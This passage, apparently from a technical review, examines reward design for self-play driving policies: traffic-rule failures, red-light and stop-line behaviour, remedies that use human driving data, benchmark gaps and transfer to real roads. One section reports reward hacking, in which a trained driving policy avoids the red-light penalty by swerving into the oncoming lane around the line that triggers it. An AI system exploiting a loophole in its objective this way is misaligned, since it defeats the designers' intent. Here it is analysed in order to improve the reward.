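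If the idle optimum caused the failure, a moving start should help Roach's reward, and rewarding idling should damage CaRL's. Removing the reward for waiting from Roach's should stop the policy from lingering at green lights, but it may not be enough on clear roads, where clumsy driving would still receive less reward than standing still. If the number of terms caused the failure, neither a moving start nor removing the reward for waiting should make much difference, since Roach's reward would still have five terms.

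A car that never moves and one that immediately leaves the road could both get a Driving Score of 2. The researchers would also need to record how often cars stand still at red lights, at green lights and on clear roads, and how much reward each term contributes. Measuring how much the gradient varies between mini-batches would show whether the first run had restored the noise.

The five runs, with five seeds each, would need 400 million samples. At the 130 samples per second that Jaeger and colleagues reported for this stage of their work, they would take about 850 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 1,340 for the final CARLA run in that work.

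With a faster simulator, the test would take much less time and could include self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a minimal one-car version of GIGAFLOW to find bugs, and could train a policy in it in less than 20 minutes. Training with Roach's reward in GIGAFLOW, first with one car and then with many copies of the policy, would show whether moving traffic helps a policy early in training avoid the idle optimum or whether all the copies learn to stand still.

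## What do policies trained on these rewards still get wrong?

A policy can learn to drive without reliably learning to follow traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues followed GIGAFLOW's recipe with the aim of eventually driving a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and manually checked how their policy behaved at junctions, crosswalks and traffic lights. The policy gave way inconsistently at stop lines and crosswalks, for which it had no reward. It was penalized for running red lights, but sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line that triggered it.

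### A self-play driver for Tartu

Sisask and colleagues modified PufferDrive to run on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of drivable lanes. Each episode places 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a random 200-metre square for 20 to 40 seconds. They share it with stationary vehicles and with pedestrians who cross the road on fixed paths. The reward sums eight terms, where C is a random weight and v is the speed in metres per second:

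| Term | Reward | Range of C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | None |
| Hitting another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering above 3 m/s² | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Lane position | A small reward near the preferred position, a penalty further away | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
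| Lane direction | Up to −C per step for facing against the traffic | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more | Up to +0.00025 per step | None |

As in GIGAFLOW, each agent observes its own reward weights. For testing, the team set every weight to its highest value. A car then loses 2 points for crashing at 10 metres per second, as much as it earns from eight waypoints, and 1 point for running a red light.

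The reward has no term for stop signs or for letting pedestrians cross. The Tartu map uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there, so the team treated every such line as a place where the car should stop only if it has to give way.

The team trained two networks for eight to ten days each on a single GPU. The Deep Sets model summarizes each group of nearby objects by taking the maximum of every feature, while the Transformer can relate each object to every other. The Deep Sets model runs faster, so it collected 630 years of driving, compared with 57 for the Transformer.

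During training, each vehicle steered and accelerated up to 10 percent more or less than the policy commanded, and the policy could not observe by how much. Models trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

### Why did the models score so far below GIGAFLOW?

| | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes, Driving Score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
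| LAV routes, Driving Score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6, Driving Score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Longest6, route completion | 36 | 67 | 99 |
| Longest6, vehicle collision rate | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Waymax, GIGAFLOW's combined score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles on Longest6 almost as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. It lost most of its points by failing to finish routes and by breaking traffic rules. Running red lights was its most frequent infraction. Its average route completion was 67 percent, so it could not have scored above 67 even without infractions. In 45 percent of CARLA scenarios, the policies left their route by going the wrong way at an intersection, often because stopped vehicles were blocking the path to the next waypoint.

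Several differences besides the reward could explain the gap. Both Tartu models have about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as GIGAFLOW's, although larger models did little better in the team's preliminary tests. GIGAFLOW trained on 9,500 years of driving, about 15 times as much as the Deep Sets model and 170 times as much as the Transformer. It also trained on distorted copies of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu models were tested on CARLA's roads without having trained on them.

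An open-source reproduction supports the view that the recipe itself works. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger (who also led the work on CaRL) and colleagues, reports agents that match GIGAFLOW's benchmark performance after training only on CARLA maps. This result makes maps and training more likely explanations for the low Tartu scores, but nobody has changed them one at a time.

The overall scores are therefore weak evidence against GIGAFLOW's reward. The individual failures are more informative, because Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of them and could often trace a failure to something missing from the reward.

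### Traffic rules without a reward

To test who gives way, the team staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. None did, so the policy had learned to negotiate junctions without any reward for doing so beyond the collision penalty.

The policy had not learned who has priority. The car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the 63 meetings and the car on the side road in the other 41 percent. If the cars had decided by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one meeting. The policy was probably reacting to the other car's position and speed.

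Self-play gives the policy little reason to learn the legal rule. Both cars run the same network, so they can coordinate who goes first without using the sign, and the reward is about the same whichever car waits. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that driving has many such workable conventions, and self-play can converge on one that people don't use. A human on the main road expects cars on the side road to wait, and has to brake if the policy pulls out as it would in front of a copy of itself.

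Data from training also suggest that the policy depends on cooperation. In 49 percent of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a collision weight below 0.1, compared with the 19 percent expected if the weights made no difference. When one car had a low weight, the other car's weight hardly affected the number of collisions. Sisask and colleagues suggest that one careful driver has only a limited ability to prevent a crash.

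The stop-sign violations in CARLA show what the collision penalty can teach by itself. The team watched 117 of them:

- In 62 percent, there was no other vehicle at the intersection, or none that the car had to deal with.
- In 24 percent, the car stopped to give way, but before or after the sign.
- In 14 percent, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

In most of these cases the car broke the rule without endangering anyone. A policy that only learns to avoid collisions gains no reward by stopping at an empty junction, and Sisask and colleagues did not intend it to stop there, since they treat the lines as yield signs. The 14 percent are more serious because the car also failed to give way when it should have.

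At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 percent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the policy stopped in front of the crosswalk in 14 percent of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 percent, and drove across in front of them in the remaining 15 percent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85 percent, but pedestrians might not feel safe when a car passes behind them.

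The pedestrians in training follow their paths whatever the cars do, so a car cannot influence them by stopping. The policy's inputs also do not label pedestrians, because the perception system on the team's real car does not distinguish them from vehicles. The policy has to recognize pedestrians by their size and speed.

Some lawful behaviour did emerge without a dedicated reward. The team set up 128 turns in which the car started in the wrong lane, and the policy changed lanes before turning in all but one. It moved over early for about 90 percent of right turns, but for left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn, which would give a human driver behind it little warning.

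### Avoiding the red-light penalty

Reward hacking means collecting reward or avoiding a penalty in a way the designer did not intend. The Tartu simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection, and penalizes a car for touching the line while it is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the Transformer avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line into the intersection.

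The reward penalizes this detour only lightly. The car loses at most 0.025 points per step for facing against the traffic, so it loses about 0.25 points for one second in the oncoming lane if the simulator measures its heading relative to that lane. Crossing the red line carries a penalty of 1 point. Raising that penalty would not fix the problem, because the detour avoids it entirely.

In the other 84 percent of violations, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. The Tartu reward, which the policy was trained on, allows this, but CARLA counts it as an infraction unless the car has fully entered the intersection. Much of the Transformer's poor record at red lights therefore comes from the difference between these two rules.

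GIGAFLOW had almost no red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe that it modelled lights and penalties in much the same way as the Tartu system. They do not explain the difference, and the penalty for driving on the wrong side does not seem to account for it. At 10 metres per second and with the highest weights, that penalty is about 0.28 points per second in GIGAFLOW, close to the 0.25 in the Tartu system.

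### The case for more reward terms

Sisask and colleagues propose two new penalties, for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross and for driving through an intersection on a red light. The red-light penalty would apply in every lane, so the detour would no longer work. It could also bring the reward closer to CARLA's definition.

However, a red-light penalty needs to account for when the car entered the intersection. Lights in the Tartu simulator change at random, after as little as half a second, so a car could enter lawfully and still be in the intersection when the light turns red. Penalizing that car would punish it for something it could not predict.

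The main advantage of explicit terms is that a designer can state the rule and check whether the policy follows it. *TerraZero* already does this with fixed penalties for red lights and stop lines. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes compliance with traffic rules in the summed reward of its self-play policy. Reward conditioning can make such terms adjustable after training.

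Some rules are hard to turn into a formula. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line. A car that pulls out without stopping may have done nothing wrong if the nearest vehicle on the main road is far away or about to turn off. To score the decision, the simulator would have to determine whether the car forced the other driver to brake.

Each new term also needs a weight and can interact with the others. In V-Max, for example, comfort fell after the designers added a group of terms that included one for comfort. Cornelisse and colleagues call reward engineering labour-intensive and brittle, and cite GIGAFLOW's nine terms as an example.

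### The case for a little human data

Human driving data can supply conventions that are hard to write down. Two projects add it to self-play while keeping a simple reward based on goals, collisions and leaving the road. Both first train a model to imitate people, then penalize the self-play policy for actions to which that model assigns low probability.

They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a human model h and a policy π, one version is

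KL(h ‖ π) = Σ h(a) × log(h(a) / π(a))

with the sum running over all possible actions a. The divergence is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. Suppose the human model brakes with probability 0.9 when another car approaches a junction. If the policy brakes with probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. If it brakes with probability 0.01, the divergence is about 3.8. The policy can therefore differ somewhat from people at little cost, but it pays heavily for almost ruling out what they usually do.

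*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a large model of human driving trained on about 500,000 Waymo scenes. During self-play, this model takes the whole scene as input and assigns a probability to every action of every agent, so the policy gets feedback at each step. The policy is small, with about 65,000 parameters, and was trained for a billion steps.

The policy scored 0.741 for realism on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, compared with 0.710 for ordinary self-play. This score measures how closely simulated movements match recorded ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy also collided less often than two imitation models, which had collision rates of 6 and 17 percent.

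Chang and colleagues also tried rewarding the policy directly for actions that were likely under the human model. This barely helped, and the KL penalty accounted for nearly all of the gain. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching goals slightly improved realism. Even a human model with a realism score of only 0.64 produced a policy that scored 0.73.

Cornelisse and colleagues asked how little human data would be enough. They took drives by expert humans in Waymo's own cars and trained imitation models on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of them. They then froze each model and repeated their self-play training with the same goal-and-collision reward, adding 0.075 times the KL divergence to PPO's loss. In the test, one car drove among replayed humans in 10,000 unseen scenes:

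| Human data | At-fault collisions | Off road | Reached the goal without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Using thirty minutes of driving data, or 0.04 percent of the Waymo training data, cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. This mainly improved how the car behaved around other road users. But the share of successful drives hardly changed, because the car left the road more often.

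The remaining collisions were also milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour (24 km/h) fell from 23 percent without human data to 2 percent with it. Above that level, the risk of serious injury rises substantially. The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data and did not improve with more.

Human data also reduced some of the hurry that discounting encourages. The policy trained with human data took 6.4 seconds to finish on average, compared with 3.8 seconds without it. It also kept larger gaps and yielded more at intersections, according to the researchers' own review of videos.

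The human model trained on 30 minutes of data succeeded in only 37 percent of scenes when it drove by itself among replayed humans, so the policy did more than copy it. The policy learned to drive competently through self-play, and the human data influenced which of many workable styles it adopted.

### Which remedy fits which failure?

Human data looks more promising for deciding who goes first at a junction. Sisask and colleagues have no formula for this, so they suggest combining human data with self-play. The red-light loophole needs a better penalty, since the rule is clear and only its implementation was faulty.

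The evidence that human data helps does not yet cover traffic law. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents receive no information about traffic lights or stop lines, so no amount of human driving data could teach them to obey either. In the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the version trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent of cases.

Driving conventions also vary between places. The Waymo recordings come from the United States, while many residential junctions in Tartu give priority to the car on the right. Half an hour of local driving would be easy to record, but it might contain few examples of the rarer rules. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) instead adapts a policy through self-play on a map of the new city. This needs no local recordings, but a map alone may not show how people there negotiate with one another.

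### What the benchmarks leave out

The Tartu Transformer scored 96 on Waymax and 23 on Longest6, a CARLA benchmark. Part of the difference arises because running red lights and stop signs lowers the Longest6 score but not the Waymax score. The tests also use different roads and traffic.

nuPlan's closed-loop score does not count red lights either, and CaRL's reward for nuPlan has no penalty for them. That policy's score of 93.1 therefore gives no indication of whether it would stop at an empty junction when the light is red. A reward designed to match a benchmark will usually share its omissions unless the designer adds something, as CaRL's designers did with their lane-centring penalty in CARLA.

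Benchmarks can also discourage useful training methods. *DriveZero* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi EV, describes a planner that can train either alone among scripted and replayed traffic or with copies of itself. Self-play improved its nuPlan scores only slightly. The developers attribute this to nuPlan's background vehicles, which follow rules, so a car gains nothing by interacting naturally with them. They still use the self-play version for real-world driving.

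Scores that compare a car with recorded human drivers can favour worse driving. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains that a common measure, the average distance from the human driver's path, can give a worse score to a car that stays in its lane at a different speed from the human than to one that swerves off the road. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that when sensor noise made a recorded car appear to collide, the realism score they used favoured simulated cars that repeated the collision.

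### From simulation to real roads

Nearly all the policies compared so far receive accurate positions and speeds from the simulator. Real sensors miss objects hidden behind walls or other vehicles and measure some of the objects they detect inaccurately. Sisask and colleagues say that training must include both kinds of error before a policy can work in practice. They consider their own policy's collision and off-road rates too high for real traffic.

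Two projects transfer self-play policies to camera images. Rowe and colleagues first train a teacher that receives the true state of the scene. A student then drives in a simple rendered world made of boxes and learns to copy the teacher's actions in the situations it reaches. They then retrain only the student's perception on real images. Xiong and colleagues skip the rendered world and train the student to match its teacher's action probabilities on 1.83 million camera frames, each paired with the true state of the scene.

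Both teams report that their policies matched or exceeded earlier camera-based planners in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator reconstructed from real recordings. Xiong and colleagues' student also performed nearly as well as its teacher, which receives the true state of the scene. But Rowe and colleagues' best student completed only 50 percent of its routes on average, about the same as an imitation planner with the same architecture.

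Road tests have begun, but so far they provide little evidence about reward design. Plus' *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the company uses self-play to train autonomous trucks. KE:SAI has introduced a research vehicle for real-world tests, while *TerraZero* leaves transfer to physical vehicles for future work.

*DriveZero* comes closest to connecting a known reward with real driving. Its planner gets a bonus for reaching a goal, penalties for major failures, and a small reward at each step, which is the product of six scores for safety, compliance and comfort. The version trained without self-play scored 94.3 on nuPlan in reactive traffic, higher than both GIGAFLOW and CaRL, but the version that Xiaomi deploys on real roads was trained with self-play.
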